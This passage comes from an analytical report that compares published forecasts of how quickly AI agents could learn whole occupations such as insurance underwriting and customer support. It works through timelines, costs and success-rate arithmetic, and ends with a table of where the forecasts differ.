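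Both forecasts stop when the agent meets the standard at its first employer. Capturing the whole occupation also requires the agent to work at an employer whose files it has never seen. If a second insurer agreed at the start to let the agent work there, this would add at least one more round, or about three months. If the developer looks for a second insurer only after finishing at the first, it has to wait for access again.

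We can partly check the difference between the two jobs using Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores. A language model rated non-physical tasks from 1 to 10 on eight properties that make reinforcement learning easier, such as whether a grader can check the result and whether software can simulate the setting. They then rescaled the average to a 0–100 scale. Insurance claims and policy processing clerks, who do some of the paperwork around underwriting, score 70. The group of office occupations that includes customer support averages 53, and the business and financial group that includes underwriters averages 50.

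The scores differ by only three points, while one forecast is nearly three times as long as the other. But the scores measure how well a job suits reinforcement learning, and don't account for how long a firm takes to agree or how rarely an unusual factory turns up. Across all occupations, the lowest-scoring properties were how easily results can be checked and how similar cases are, which are two of the main difficulties in underwriting.

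### Where published forecasts disagree

Published forecasts run from about a year to two decades, but they use different starting points and count different things as success.

Davidson, writing for Forethought, guesses at most a year for most work in competitive industries, counted from the end of an intelligence explosion, the burst of automated AI research he expects. He gives no date for the explosion, but would be surprised if data problems more than doubled its length. If the explosion begins in 2029 and would otherwise last a year, his guess implies 2031 at the latest, or 2032 if data problems double the explosion's length.

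His assumptions fit the underwriting formula fairly well. If the agent learns as efficiently as a person, four months of recordings may be enough. Adding four months for access and two three-month rounds brings the total to 14 months, of which access and testing take up eight. His estimate of a year is therefore plausible for a cooperative insurer, once the learning methods he describes exist.

In *Training AI will take longer than you think*, Hugh-Jones predicts a *slow grind*, one occupation at a time. He gives no date either, but his doubts about transfer can go into the formula. Setting transfer to zero in the middle underwriting case doubles collection to 24 months and brings the total to 49 months. That is slow for one occupation, but the whole process becomes a grind only if some occupations have to be done after others. A developer that worked on 100 occupations at a time would need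 ten batches, or about 41 years, to cover all 923. If developers worked on all of them at once, it would take about four years.

Some people in online debates about AI are more optimistic, though they accept that present methods learn inefficiently. They argue that developers can keep finding valuable skills their models lack, building training material for them and including it in the next model. This might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even without a breakthrough. The process could also speed up as models generalise better and do more of the building of training environments themselves.

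In the middle case for underwriting, a batch takes 37 months, so three fit in a decade. Covering every occupation would mean working on about 310 at a time, at a cost of $4 billion to $7 billion per batch. Large developers could afford that. Finding a set of willing firms for each occupation looks harder, as does finding about 12,000 reviewers, at 40 per occupation. Physical work still could not be captured, and Piore's doubts about dividing jobs into tasks apply here more than anywhere.

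Ioannis Antonoglou, co-founder and chief technology officer of the AI developer Reflection AI, attributes the delay to how firms work. He thinks companies will have to abandon long-standing practices and find new ways to measure and carry out their work (Albergotti, 2026, *The AI era will redefine business*). He estimates that this will take "maybe a decade or two decades" (Neely, 2026, *Data captures the output, not the work (Semafor)*). His reason is that companies record finished work but not the calls and remarks that explain it.

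Antonoglou told Turing Post that most of the ingredients already exist for agents that can do almost anything a person does on a computer. Neely points out that Antonoglou sells models meant for this rebuilding, and that a machine might learn a job from its outcomes without the missing context. That is more likely in customer support than in underwriting, where outcomes take years to arrive. Antonoglou is also estimating how long firms will take to reorganise, and an agent could learn the job well before they finish.

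Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. This conflicts with Davidson's view that competition would force firms to adopt AI quickly after an intelligence explosion.

Ho's forecast covers only his own job at Epoch AI. In February 2026 he gave even odds that AI would be able to rebuild a complex interactive web page by late 2027, publish an article on two websites by mid-2028, and write an article he would want to use by late 2028 or early 2029. He gave none of the three more than a 10% chance by the end of 2026. If each had even odds by early 2029 and the three were independent, the chance that AI could do all of them would be one in eight.

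He also expects to move on to other work as AI takes over these tasks. Once AI can prepare podcast questions, for instance, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups during the recording. He therefore allows "a handful more years" after 2029 before AI can replace him. An underwriter could make a similar forecast in an afternoon by choosing three regular tasks, giving them to an agent and writing down what went wrong.

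Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, have far more data, but on separate tasks. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to models' answers on over 6,000 kinds of task that involve text. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models did a minimally acceptable job on just over 70% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it starts at $f_0$ and halves every $h$ years, then after $y$ years it is

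$$f = f_0 \times 2^{-y/h}$$

Going from 30% to 10% would take 3.5 to 4.4 years, until 2029 or early 2030. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

Their forecast shows how much general progress might help without anyone collecting material for a particular job. It can't replace the job forecasts, because the models answered written versions of tasks and didn't have to learn one firm's habits. Small failure rates also add up over a whole case. If an underwriting file needs five tasks and an agent succeeds at each 88% of the time, the agent completes only 53% of files without a mistake, assuming the failures are independent. With a 97% success rate on each task, it completes 86%.

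The remaining five forecasts differ mainly in a few inputs to the formula:

| | Hugh-Jones | Antonoglou | Task-by-task training | Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Davidson** | Examples needed per job | Access to firms | Examples needed per job | Number of rounds |
| **Hugh-Jones** | | Access to firms | Jobs learned at the same time | Transfer |
| **Antonoglou** | | | Access to firms | Access to firms |
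| **Task-by-task training** | | | | Number of rounds |

Hugh-Jones doubts that skills carry over between jobs, whereas Ho expects general gains in coding, writing and computer use to carry over to his own work. A developer could test this now by measuring how much transfer reduces the number of examples an agent needs. The number of rounds is harder to predict because, Ho argues, people often discover what else a job requires only after an agent has learned the obvious parts.
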